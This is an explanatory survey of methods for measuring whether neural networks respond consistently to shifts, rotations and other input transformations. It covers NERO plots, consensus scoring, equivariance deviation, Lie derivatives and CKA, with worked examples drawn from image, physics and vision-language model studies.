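For object detection, Zhao and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on objects from five COCO classes: cars, bottles, cups, chairs and books. They cropped a 128 × 128 pixel window from each photograph and shifted the object within it by moving the window up to 64 pixels in each direction. They used only photographs in which the window never reached the photograph's edge, so the test needed no black background. In one training run the object was always centered in the window, and in another its position was random.

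The NERO plot for shifts is a square heatmap with the horizontal shift on one axis and the vertical shift on the other. The aggregate plot of the detector trained on centered objects had a small bright spot in the middle, so it worked only for small shifts. The detector trained on random positions had evenly high scores over a wide range of shifts.

The individual plot of one image looked different, with dark regions along its left edge even for the detector trained on random positions. At one of these dark positions, the detail view showed three predicted boxes, one of which had an IoU of about 0.7 with the true box. At a bright position nearby, the detector also predicted three boxes, including a good one, but ranked them differently by confidence. The plot scores only the most confident box, so it was dark where a worse box ranked first. The detector could still locate the object, but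 its confidence in the boxes changed with the shift.

An aggregate plot can easily hide such regions. If every image had a dark region covering 5% of the shifts, but in a different place for each image, the average would be slightly lower everywhere and the plateau would still look even. Not every dark region is a fault, however, because at a shift of 64 pixels the center of the object is on the edge of the window and much of the object may be out of view.

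### Fluid flow and three-dimensional objects

Particle image velocimetry measures how a fluid moves. Physicists add small particles to the fluid, film them, and use pairs of frames to estimate the velocity at each point, which gives a field of arrows. Rotating both frames by 90° should move each arrow to its new position and turn it by 90°. Swapping the two frames should reverse every arrow. The eight rotations and reflections of a square, each with the frames in original or swapped order, form a group of 16 transformations. Quarter turns and reflections map the pixels of a square image exactly onto each other, so they add no blur or empty corners.

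Zhao and colleagues compared a neural network, PIV-LiteFlowNet-en, with the Gunnar-Farneback method, a conventional algorithm that needs no training. They trained the network on 8,794 image pairs from six types of flow and tested both methods on 120 pairs. The conventional algorithm had consistently lower errors and was almost perfectly equivariant.

Zhao and colleagues also drew a small error map for each of the 16 transformations to show where in the flow the errors occur, because a plot with one square per transformation averages the error over the whole picture. A physicist who tried the program said that the difficult part of a turbulent flow is often much smaller than the rest, so an average error helps little. The physicist found a cluster of high-variance image pairs in the scatterplot and said that it contained the interesting samples.

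The last case is the classification of point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of an object. Zhao and colleagues trained a network called Point Transformer on digital models of everyday objects, with and without random rotations. Describing a rotation in three dimensions takes three numbers, two for the direction of its axis and one for its angle, so a single flat plot cannot show all rotations. The researchers tested only axes that lie in one of three planes (x–y, x–z or y–z) and drew one round plot for each plane. The direction from the center of the plot gives the axis, and the distance from the center gives the angle, up to 180°.

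The aggregate plots of the network trained without rotations were bright only near the center, where the angles are small. The individual plot of a bathtub also had a bright stripe, because the network recognized the bathtub after large turns around the vertical axis but not around other axes. The aggregate plots did not show this distinction. The plots do not cover axes outside the three planes, such as one from a corner of a cube to the opposite corner.

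### Consensus as a substitute for labels

Scoring against the transformed truth requires a label for every input. For unlabeled data, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing each output with what they call the consensus, the average of the model's own outputs after each transformation has been undone:

consensus(x) = average over g of g⁻¹f(gx).

The true box for the pedestrian from earlier has its left and right edges at 40 and 90 pixels. Suppose we shift the image right by 0, 5 and 10 pixels, and the detector always gets the top and bottom edges right but doesn't move the box correctly for the 10-pixel shift.

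| Shift | Predicted edges | Edges after undoing the shift | IoU with the true box | IoU with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 90 | 40, 90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 45, 95 | 40, 90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 44, 94 | 34, 84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The average left edge is (40 + 40 + 34)/3 = 38, and the average right edge is 88. Both scoring methods give the lowest score at a shift of 10 pixels, but the contrast is smaller with the consensus because the bad box pulls the average toward itself and away from the two good boxes.

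Now suppose the detector follows every shift exactly but always places the box 20 pixels too far to the right. After we undo the shifts, all three predictions have edges at 60 and 110, and so does the consensus. Each prediction then has an IoU of 1 with the consensus but only 0.43 with the true box, so comparing predictions with the consensus does not reveal an error that is the same across the whole orbit.

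Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, give the exact relation for squared error. If z_g is the output after undoing transformation g, z̄ is the average of these outputs, and y is the truth, then

average of (z_g − y)² = (z̄ − y)² + average of (z_g − z̄)².

The left side is the total error, which is the sum of the consensus error and the spread of the outputs around the consensus. Only the spread can be computed without labels. For the left edge in the table, the consensus error is 4 and the spread is 8, for a total of 12. For the detector that is always 20 pixels off, the total is 400 and the spread is zero.

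Consensus also needs outputs that can sensibly be averaged. A detector's most confident box might surround the pedestrian at half of the shifts and a cyclist 100 pixels away at the other half. The average box would lie between them and might contain neither. For one photograph, Zhao and colleagues found that plots made with consensus were very similar to those made with labels. They did not measure how reliable consensus is over a dataset, or how good a model must be for it to work.

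A later chemistry experiment tested whether the average is closer to the truth than a single output. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of molecules, which show how a molecule absorbs or scatters light. Rotating a molecule should not change its spectrum. They scored each predicted spectrum against a reference from quantum-mechanical calculations, where 1 is a perfect match, and the mean score over 7,184 molecules was above 0.99.

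For several molecules, they overlaid the predicted spectra under 760 rotations and inversions, which is close to an individual NERO plot. The score for the Raman spectrum of 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation. Almost all of this variation came from a single carbon atom's contribution. Averaging over all orientations did not bring the spectrum closer to the reference.

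They also took the spectra that scored below 0.98, left out molecules with doubtful reference structures, and predicted each remaining spectrum with the molecule in 24 random orientations. Averaging the predictions clearly improved only one spectrum, from 0.89 to 0.96. The variation between orientations was more useful for locating errors. In 44 of 61 infrared spectra, the strong peak furthest from the reference was also among the three most sensitive to orientation, compared with 14 expected by chance. The same was true in 105 of 126 Raman spectra, compared with 57 expected by chance. Abbott and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to orientation is probably a symptom of molecular structures the network has not learned well, and that the cause is gaps in the training data.

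### The number of model runs

Shifting an image by −64 to 64 pixels along each axis gives 129 × 129 = 16,641 versions. Testing every version of 1,000 images takes about 16.6 million model runs, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary evaluation. At 100 runs per second, one image takes almost three minutes and the whole set takes 46 hours. Testing a second model doubles the number of runs. The fluid-flow test needed only 16 × 120 = 1,920 runs for each method.

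Testing fewer transformations saves time but can miss failures. Shifting in steps of four pixels takes 33 × 33 = 1,089 runs per image, or about three hours for 1,000 images. But a network that subsamples with a stride of four is most likely to respond consistently to exactly these shifts. An odd step size or random shifts would avoid this problem. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) tested every whole-pixel shift within a smaller range of up to 10 pixels each way, which took 441 runs per image.

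The number of runs also depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate typical behavior or find rare failures. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations of a molecule were enough for a stable estimate of the average and the spread. But if a model fails on 2% of an orbit, ten random samples miss the failure 82% of the time. For continuous groups, such as rotations by any angle, no finite test covers the whole orbit. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) therefore treats results from a finite set of transformations as evidence about that set only.

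### Groups without a natural layout

Rotations in a plane can be laid out around a circle, and shifts on a square grid. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other groups of transformations need more careful design. Their example is a network of nodes, where the order in which the nodes are listed should not affect a model's answer. Ten nodes can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, which have no natural arrangement on a page. Rewordings of a question have no natural arrangement either.

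Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* by not plotting individual transformations. For each input, they undo the transformations on the outputs and calculate the standard deviation of the results. This is the square root of the spread in Shen and colleagues' formula, and would be about 2.8 pixels for the left edge in the table of boxes. They also divide the output into components that respond differently to transformations, much as a sound can be divided into frequencies. A molecule's energy should not change under rotation, so any component of it that does change is an error.

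Their heatmaps have one row for each type of component and show how its size changes during training. The method works for any finite group and for many continuous ones, including rotations in three dimensions. Like consensus, it needs no labels and so cannot detect an error common to the whole orbit. It also doesn't show which transformation causes a failure, whereas showing this is the main purpose of a NERO plot.

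Other visual tools overlap with NERO but serve different purposes. *KnowledgeVIS* (2024) displays the words that a language model predicts for a blank in a sentence. Its heatmap shows probabilities, with one column for each variant of the sentence and one row for each group of words with similar meanings. A user can see which predictions change with the wording, but the heatmap doesn't score them against a correct answer. *VisMoDAl* (2025) helps users examine how image captions change when the images are corrupted. A consensus would require undoing the corruption, which is generally impossible because corruption destroys information.

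### What the case studies and interviews support

In all four cases, Zhao and colleagues chose pairs of models that they expected to differ, so that they could check whether the plots reflect known differences. Three pairs consisted of the same network trained with and without varied positions or orientations, and the fourth compared a neural network with an algorithm they expected to be equivariant. The plots showed the expected differences, but the cases give less evidence that NERO helps people find faults they do not already expect. The best example of an unexpected fault is the detector's dark regions, which came from a change in confidence order that one would not predict from the training setup.

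Only two people gave feedback on the program, both PhD students at the same institution who had not worked on NERO. A machine-learning researcher tried the versions for object detection and point clouds, and a physicist tried the one for fluid flow. Zhao and colleagues guided them through examples, then let them explore. Both were enthusiastic. The machine-learning researcher, who used the detection version for about ten minutes, said that comparing two aggregate plots was "pretty much as fast as looking at two numbers". But neither person had to find a fault unknown to the developers, and nobody compared their work with that of people who had only the usual scores.

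Such limited evidence is common for this kind of software. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, all published before NERO. Most of the tools were meant to help people improve a model or its data, but the papers often did not test whether people made those improvements. Many relied on well-known datasets and a few experts, some of whom had helped design the tool. NERO's testers had no part in its design, but it too was demonstrated on well-known datasets, including MNIST and COCO. Zhao and colleagues list a more thorough user survey as future work.

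## Can invariance be measured separately from accuracy?

A NERO plot usually scores each output against the truth, so a low score can mean that the model is unstable, wrong, or both. To measure invariance by itself, an evaluator has to compare the model's outputs with each other. The flip rate does this for answers but doesn't measure changes in the probabilities behind an answer. Kvinge and colleagues proposed a measure that works for any kind of output, as long as the evaluator can define a distance between two outputs.

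### Empirical equivariance deviation

For a model f, a set of test inputs D and a finite group G, the empirical equivariance deviation is

E(f, G) = (1 / (|D| |G|)) Σ_x Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x)).

Here |D| is the number of inputs and |G| the number of transformations. The output for a transformed input is f(gx), and m is the distance between that output and a reference, g f̂(x). A deviation of zero means the model was perfectly equivariant on every input and transformation tested.

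The reference f̂(x) depends on the task. If the output should not change, f̂(x) is the consensus (the average output over the orbit), and g does not change it. If every transformation except the identity should change the output, as when a box follows a shift, f̂(x) is the output for the original input. An error on the original then affects the distance measured for every other transformation. Suppose a detector is tested at three shifts, one of which is zero, and misplaces the left edge of a box by 6 pixels at one of them. The average distance from the reference is 2 pixels if the error occurs in a shifted picture, but 4 pixels if it occurs in the unshifted one.

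Kvinge and colleagues compare a classifier's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the classes, and it is zero when p and q are identical. In the invented example below, a classifier receives one image in four rotations and divides its probability between "4" and "9".

| Rotation | Probability of "4" | Probability of "9" | KL divergence from the average |
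|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.144 |
| 90° | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 180° | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.094 |
| 270° | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

The entry for 0° is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.144. The deviation for this image is the average of the four entries, 0.063. The classifier predicts "4" every time, so the flip rate is zero, but the deviation reflects the drop in confidence at 180°. Because the calculation does not use the label, the deviation would be the same if the correct label were 9.

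The deviation for a test set is an average over inputs, so, like accuracy, it can hide differences between them. Eleven images that all behave like the one in the table have an average deviation of 0.063. Now suppose the classifier's output for each of ten images is the same at every rotation, but it is certain that the eleventh is a "4" at two angles and a "9" at the other two. The eleventh image has a deviation of ln 2, or 0.693, and the average over all eleven is again 0.063.

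An evaluator can recover the difference at no extra cost by keeping the term for each input,

e(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x)),

and reporting how these values are distributed. Keeping the individual distances as well gives a response profile that needs no labels. The number of inputs matters more for this purpose than for the average. Kvinge and colleagues used only 50 random inputs per dataset, because adding more did not substantially change their results. But a sample that small can easily miss rare unstable inputs.

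### Equal accuracy with different invariance

In their main experiment, Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten rotation-equivariant ones on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Every layer of the equivariant networks was designed to be equivariant to rotations by multiples of 45°. All 20 networks were more than 98% accurate, so they could differ little in accuracy.

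The deviation did distinguish the networks, with the equivariant ones more invariant in both their output probabilities and their features, the numbers that a network passes to its final classification step. The researchers measured deviation under eight rotations, using KL divergence for the probabilities and straight-line distance for the features.

The two designs also reached invariance in different ways. In the ordinary networks, the features and output probabilities became more invariant during training, but the intermediate layers hardly became more equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks achieve invariance mainly in their final layers.

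A second experiment used overhead images of ships, which have no natural upright orientation. For each of four network designs, Kvinge and colleagues trained five networks from scratch and five that had been pretrained on ImageNet. The networks trained from scratch had more invariant features, though the difference in invariance was less clear in the output probabilities. The pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate, so ranking the networks by accuracy would have been a poor guide to the invariance of their features.

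### How the choice of distance changes the result

Distances between features need a scale, because multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes the distances ten times larger without changing the network's answers. Kvinge and colleagues therefore divide each distance by a typical distance between the features of different images.

This division helped reverse a result in the digit experiment. When the researchers replaced straight-line distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths, the ordinary networks looked more invariant than the equivariant ones. Without the division, the equivariant networks again looked more invariant. One explanation is that the equivariant networks place versions of the same image closer together, while the ordinary networks place different images further apart.

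Suppose, for example, that in an equivariant network the average similarity is 0.98 between versions of one image and 0.5 between different images, while in an ordinary network the averages are 0.96 and 0.3. The ratios are 1.96 and 3.2, so the ordinary network looks more invariant by ratio even though its features change more between versions of an image. The better comparison depends on the use. The ratio suits a program that searches for similar pictures, because the program needs versions of one image to be close together relative to other images.

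*Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022) demonstrates another weakness of cosine similarity, which is that adding the same amount to every number can change the score even though the pattern stays the same. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 1 to every number gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.8. In a network trained on CIFAR10, scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the layer's signals. Motyka reduced this to 0.11 by using the Pearson correlation instead, which subtracts each list's mean first.

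Such reversals do not always occur. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes and compared four distances between outputs. All four gave the same main ordering of transformations by difficulty, though they agreed less closely for translations than for changes of scale. However, three of the four are closely related comparisons of probabilities, and all four measure differences in the final output, whereas Kvinge and colleagues found their reversal in internal features.

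### Networks that barely respond to their input

Kvinge and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. Their output probabilities were far more invariant than those of either kind of trained network, because an untrained network gives almost the same probabilities for every image, including every rotation of one image. However, the untrained networks' features, measured relative to the distance between images, were much less invariant than those of the trained networks.

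A low deviation can thus mean that a model ignores rotation or that it ignores nearly everything. The orbit-variance share, which Cha and colleagues define, separates these cases better by comparing variation within orbits with variation between inputs. If V_g is the average squared distance of the outputs from their orbit's average, and V_o is the average squared distance of the orbit averages from the overall average, the share is

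V_g / (V_g + V_o).

Suppose the digit in the table is a 4, and a second image shows a 9 for which the two columns of probabilities are swapped. For the probability of "4", V_g is 0.02125 and V_o is 0.0625, so about 25% of the variation comes from rotation. Suppose another network gives the same answers as the first, but its probabilities are only a tenth as far from 50%. Its deviation is about 0.0004 instead of 0.063, which makes it look about 150 times more invariant, but its orbit-variance share is still about 25%.

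Cha and colleagues set the share to zero for a classifier that gives every input the same probabilities, so a useless model can get a perfect score. The share also does not show whether averaging a model's predictions over the orbit would make them more accurate. Cha and colleagues tested this on readers, which identify a picture from its neural field. The table gives results for 100 CIFAR10 pictures in ten classes, averaged over five training runs.

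| What the reader uses | Orbit-variance share | Accuracy | Accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors of the stored picture | About 0% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Hidden signals after the sine function | 64% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| Hidden signals before the sine function | 77% | 21.8% | 11.4% |
| Statistics of the weights | 92% | 17.8% | 10.6% |

Perfect invariance does not imply high accuracy either. In a test with 200 stored handwritten digits, four readers' predictions never changed when Cha and colleagues reordered and rescaled the neurons, but the readers' accuracies ranged from 33.5% to 74.0%. In another test, a reader that received a standardized list of all the hidden signals and weights needed to reconstruct the picture was right 38.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the researchers first combined those numbers into the picture's pixel values, which added no information but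 put it in a form the reader had learned to use.

Evaluators need to report invariance beside accuracy, because neither determines the other. Santos-Escriche and colleagues report both for shape classifiers that they trained on small shifts and tested on larger ones. Their transformer was only a little more accurate than PointNet, a network designed for such shapes, but its probabilities changed much less under these shifts.

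### The Lie derivative and accuracy

For transformations that can be arbitrarily small, an evaluator can ask how fast the output departs from equivariance as the transformation begins. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie derivative for measuring learned equivariance*, based a measure on this rate. If g_t is a shift or rotation by an amount t, the Lie derivative at an input x is

d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

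The local equivariance error is based on how fast the output changes when the input is transformed slightly and the transformation is then undone on the output. If a detector moves a box by only 0.9 pixels when the object moves by 1, undoing the shift leaves the box 0.1 pixels behind for each pixel of movement, so the derivative is −0.1. A perfectly equivariant detector has a derivative of zero. The error is the size of this derivative, scaled by the size of the output and averaged over the data.

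The derivative obeys the chain rule, so it can be divided among a network's layers to show where equivariance is lost. But Gruver and colleagues note that it is only a proxy for equivariance to larger transformations. For example, a classifier whose output is constant for rotations of up to 5° and wrong at 90° has a derivative of zero at the original image.

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their design, and that transformers could be more equivariant than convolutional networks after training. Bruintjes et al. (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, also found a correlation between equivariance to shifts and accuracy on ImageNet. But they found that reducing a network's capacity made it more equivariant, which seems to conflict with Gruver's result for larger models.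 The results may differ because the researchers measured equivariance in different parts of the network. Motyka, whose earlier study also examined intermediate layers, found that accuracy correlated mostly with equivariance in the final layer.

A correlation across models does not make accuracy a substitute for measuring invariance, as the experiments with digits and ships show.

### Measuring equivariance inside a network

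To apply these formulas to an internal layer, the evaluator must know how its features should change when the input is transformed. The rule is obvious for a box but usually not for thousands of internal signals, because a rotation may move a signal to another position, pass it to another channel or mix several signals together. Researchers proposed two ways around this problem in 2026.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, look for patterns in a layer's feature map that correspond before and after a transformation. Each pattern is a set of weights over positions. A standard technique called canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of patterns, w_i for the original pictures and v_i for the transformed ones, whose strengths rise and fall together as much as possible. If ρ_i is the correlation for pair i and there are r pairs, the two scores are

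equivariance = (1/r) Σ_i ρ_i,

invariance = (1/r) Σ_i ρ_i |cos(w_i, v_i)|.

The equivariance score is high if the layer keeps its information in any linearly recoverable form. The invariance score also requires the information to stay in the same positions, so it can never exceed the equivariance score.

In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs in 100 classes, the equivariance score fell with depth from about 0.95 in the early layers, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both patterns appeared within the first ten passes through the training data. Lin and colleagues found that training with randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures gave higher scores in the deepest layers than training without them, with equivariance rising from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. A network can therefore gain invariance without discarding more information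 about position.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, start from a more general condition. If a layer is equivariant, its features for an original image determine its features for the rotated image, and the reverse. They test this with normalized mutual information,

2I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)),

where H is the information in each set of features and I is the information they share. The score is 1 if each set fully determines the other.

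This was computed exactly for all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels. A filter that treats all directions alike scored 1 at every quarter turn. A filter that compares left with right scored 0.195 at 90° and 270°, but 1 at 180°, where turning the image reverses the sign of the output. The test detected this relationship even though the rule was not specified in advance.

However, a score of 1 shows only that some rule connects the two sets of features, not that the rule is useful. A program that gave every possible image its own serial number would also score 1. The test also becomes uninformative when nearly every output is unique, because even randomly paired outputs then seem to determine each other. This makes it impractical for the continuous signals of real networks.

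For those networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar each image's features are to those of every other image, does the same for the rotated images, and compares the two patterns of similarity. It equals 1 if rotating the input only rotates or reflects the whole feature space. Schlesinger and colleagues compared CKA with the Lie-derivative error on networks that process sets of points. In both columns below, a lower value should mean a more equivariant network.

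| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotation | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative error ranks the untrained network best and the perfectly equivariant one worst. The equivariant network does badly because the error was calculated as if features should stay constant when the input turns, while this network's features are meant to turn with it. The untrained network does well because its features barely respond to anything, as in the earlier experiment. The assumption is less of a problem at a classifier's final output, which should stay the same when the input turns.

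Schlesinger and colleagues also found that the subspace scores count information as lost when an equivariant network moves it between channels. Subsampling a feature map without blurring it first raised a direct measure of equivariance error by 62%, but CKA did not detect the loss of equivariance. CKA also compares images with each other, so it describes a set of images and cannot be divided into a score for each one.

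### Hidden movement in vision-language models

A model can be invariant even if its internal layers are not. For example, a program could average x and y by first doubling x and then computing (2x + 2y)/4. Swapping the inputs changes the intermediate pair from (2x, y) to (2y, x), but the result is the same. Kvinge and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that if a layer is exactly invariant, everything after it is invariant too.

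Wani and colleagues examined such internal changes in vision-language models. They recorded the final layer's signals while a model answered a question in its own words, then measured how far the signals moved when they altered the picture. The table shows this drift as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated pictures, alongside the flip rate on multiple-choice questions.

| Change to the picture | Qwen3-VL-2B, drift | Qwen3-VL-2B, flip rate | Gemma-3-4B, drift | Gemma-3-4B, flip rate |
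|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4% | 6.2% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Rescaling | 5% | 7.9% | 8% | 7.1% |
| Rotation | 9% | 12.2% | 20% | 17.3% |
| Pasted text naming an answer | 78% | 19.2% | 18% | 20.3% |

Pasting text onto pictures moved Qwen3-VL-2B's signals an average of 78% of the way to those of an unrelated picture, although about four in five answers stayed the same. Wani and colleagues interpret this as instability that is not visible in the answers. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gemma-3-4B drifted far less under the same text and Qwen3-VL-2B's drift had a standard deviation of 89 percentage points, so its average describes few individual pictures. The averages also appear to include pictures whose answers changed.

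Where signals are measured also matters, because those recorded during a freely worded answer can change with the wording. Just before the answer began, when its wording could have no effect, pasting text into the picture lowered the cosine similarity to 0.87, compared with 0.99 for a shift. That is still a clear change, but some change is appropriate because the picture now contains a new sentence, which should affect the signals in a model that can read.

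Some evidence links drift to failures. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the six kinds of change that Wani and colleagues compared rank in the same order by drift as by flip rate. In Gemma-3-4B, the two rankings of eight kinds differ only in that rotation and pasted text swap places. The larger Gemma-3-12B had more drift and more flips than the 4B model.

These comparisons use averages for kinds of change or for whole models, so they do not show that a picture whose signals drift without a change of answer is more likely to fail later. To test this, researchers could measure drift under a small shift, keep only the pictures whose answer stayed the same, and check whether those with the most drift fail more often under a larger shift. They would also need to compare drift with the margin between the model's first and second choices, which is simpler to compute and already helps predict flips in compressed language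 models. Wani and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and leave the causes of drift to future work.

Changes in a model's internal representation that leave its label unchanged matter more directly when another program uses that representation. In Shifman and Weiss's test of DINOv2, shifting an image by one pixel changed which other image had the most similar representation far more often than it changed the label. A user who needs only the label can ignore most of these changes, but they alter the results of a search for similar images.

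## When is a changed answer the model's fault?

A flip is evidence of an error only if the right answer is the same for both versions of the input. This assumption underlies both flip rates and vulnerability. Suppose a rotation changes the right answer for 5 of 100 test images. A perfect classifier would have a flip rate of 5%, while a classifier that ignored rotation would have a flip rate of zero but get at least one version of each of those five images wrong.

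A changed answer may not be the model's fault, even if the right answer stays the same. The test may have caused the change by damaging the picture, or the input may be one that no user would submit.

### Transformations that change the right answer

The usual example is a handwritten 6, which looks like a 9 after a half turn. *RECON* (2025) notes that fully rotation-equivariant methods give the two digits equivalent representations, which makes it hard for later steps to tell them apart. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) explains that researchers therefore often train classifiers to be invariant only over a limited range of angles.

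Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2026), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look similar, and point out that classifiers can tell them apart with high accuracy. On this view, a rotated 6 is still a 6, and answering "9" is an error. Which view is better depends on what the rotation represents. If a form is scanned upside down, the right answer is still 6 because that is what the writer meant, but if the page is known to be upright, a shape that looks like a 9 should count as a 9.

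The range of changes that preserves the label also differs between inputs. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (Miao, Rainforth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that a yellow leaf is still a leaf when its colour is changed to green, but a lemon becomes a lime. Cropping can also change the label, since some parts of a photograph of cattle show no cattle. One fixed range for a whole dataset will therefore be too wide for some inputs or too narrow for others. For example, limiting rotations to 30° is safe for a 6 but leaves most of the orbit of an 8 untested.

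Miao and colleagues trained a second network to choose a range of transformations for each image, for example by setting a smallest and a largest angle. Training rewards this network for choosing varied transformations and penalizes it when the classifier gets a transformed image wrong. This works well for generating training data, but using it to set the limits of a test would be circular, because the range could shrink wherever the classifier fails.

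*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limits using experiments in which about 2,000 people had to recognize cars in altered images. It limits the visible loss of quality rather than the transformation's setting, because the same setting affects images differently. For example, more brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright image but easier to see in a dark one. The paper's measure is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF is an existing image-quality score that equals 1 when no quality is lost.

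In the experiments, the limit for artificial frost was 0.84 for keeping answers correct and 0.91 for keeping them the same. On images within the first limit, a model must be at least as accurate as on the originals. The limit is applied to each image separately, but accuracy is averaged over all of them, so newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

People can also check the transformed inputs directly. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) used 220 human assessors to study five programs that create inputs to make classifiers fail. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the inputs as valid, meaning recognizable as something the classifier is supposed to handle, and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time. But valid inputs did not always keep their original label. A 6 that a program has edited into a clear 9 is a valid digit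 with the wrong label, so assessors need to name what they see as well as judge whether it is recognizable. Label changes are probably more common with these programs than with ordinary small shifts, because the programs search for inputs on which the classifier's answer differs from the original label.

### Side effects of the test procedure

A picture has edges and a fixed grid of pixels, so most ways of moving it also change it in some other way.

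| Procedure | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a crop window | A strip of the scene on one side | A new strip on the other side |
| Shrinking the picture and moving it on a black background | Fine detail | A black border and unusually small objects |
| Wrap-around shift | Nothing | A seam where opposite edges meet |
| Quarter turn of a square picture | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rotation by another angle | Corners and some fine detail | Empty corners and blended pixel values |

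Azulay and Weiss note that cropping can remove information that matters for recognizing the object and leaves the two versions slightly different at their borders. A black background avoids these problems but can look unnatural. Both versions have this background, so it can't by itself explain why the answer changes between them. It can still make the classifier less stable, because it makes both pictures unlike the classifier's training data.

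Wrap-around shifts help find the cause of a flip. According to *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, small differences at the edge of a picture grow from layer to layer and spread across the whole feature map, which can destroy invariance even in a network without subsampling. A wrap-around shift brings in no new content, so it isolates the effect of subsampling. But passing this test rules out only subsampling as a cause. AFC, for example, is exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts but still changed some answers when Shifman and Weiss moved a crop window.

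*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), which introduced AFC, notes that wrap-around shifts are usually unrealistic but match what happens when an object moves across a uniform background, as in some medical images, or when a camera has a 360° view. The paper also explains that no network can guarantee the same answer under ordinary shifts, because the object may leave the frame, and then the answer should change.

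Rotation has the further problem of interpolation, except for quarter turns. As *REViT* (2026) illustrates, a 45° turn puts pixels between grid positions, so the program has to blend neighboring values. Half-pixel shifts have the same effect. Shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so the single bright pixel is now blurred across three.

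This blur can lower accuracy even in a network designed for rotation at any angle. The accuracy of one such network, described in *Harmformer* (2024), peaked at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, where rotation needs no interpolation. In this test, the network was trained on sharp images, but most of the rotated test images were blurred. An evaluator could easily mistake the lower accuracy at other angles for a failure to handle those rotations.

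Several controls can separate these effects from the rotation. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so that the corners look the same at every angle. It does this in both training and testing, because otherwise the black corners would be new to the network. An evaluator can also turn a picture by 20° and then back. If the network's answer then differs from its answer for the original, blur or lost corners alone can change the answer.

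Schlesinger and colleagues measured the damage from interpolation without a network, by applying their similarity measure, CKA, to the raw pixels of images before and after rotation. The error (1 − CKA) was exactly zero for quarter turns and about 0.0001 at the other angles they checked. When they had tested networks at angles the networks were not designed for, the errors peaked at 0.04 to 0.51, more than 300 times as high, so interpolation could not explain them. Interpolation might still affect the results of other rotation tests, because CKA is insensitive to some kinds of lost detail that might flip a classifier's answer.

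Quarter turns avoid interpolation altogether, but they are large rotations, and many objects rarely appear on their side.

### Transformed inputs that never occur in use

Photographs show baseballs in any orientation, but they usually show coffee mugs upright. Lawrence and colleagues developed a test for such preferences that needs no labels:

1. Divide the dataset in half at random.
2. Apply a random rotation to every input in one half.
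3. Train a small network to tell rotated inputs from unrotated ones.
4. Measure its accuracy on inputs that it did not see in training.

If the dataset has no preferred orientation, the two halves look alike and the network can only guess, so its accuracy is about 50%. A higher score means that the network can recognize the usual orientations. The highest possible score depends on the number of rotations. If there are r of them, and a share θ_i of the original data has orientation i, the best possible accuracy is

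1 − ½ Σ_i min(1/r, θ_i).

With four quarter turns and a dataset of upright images, the best score is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "rotated" images are turned by 0° and are indistinguishable from the originals. If half of the dataset were upright and half upside down, the best score would be 75%.

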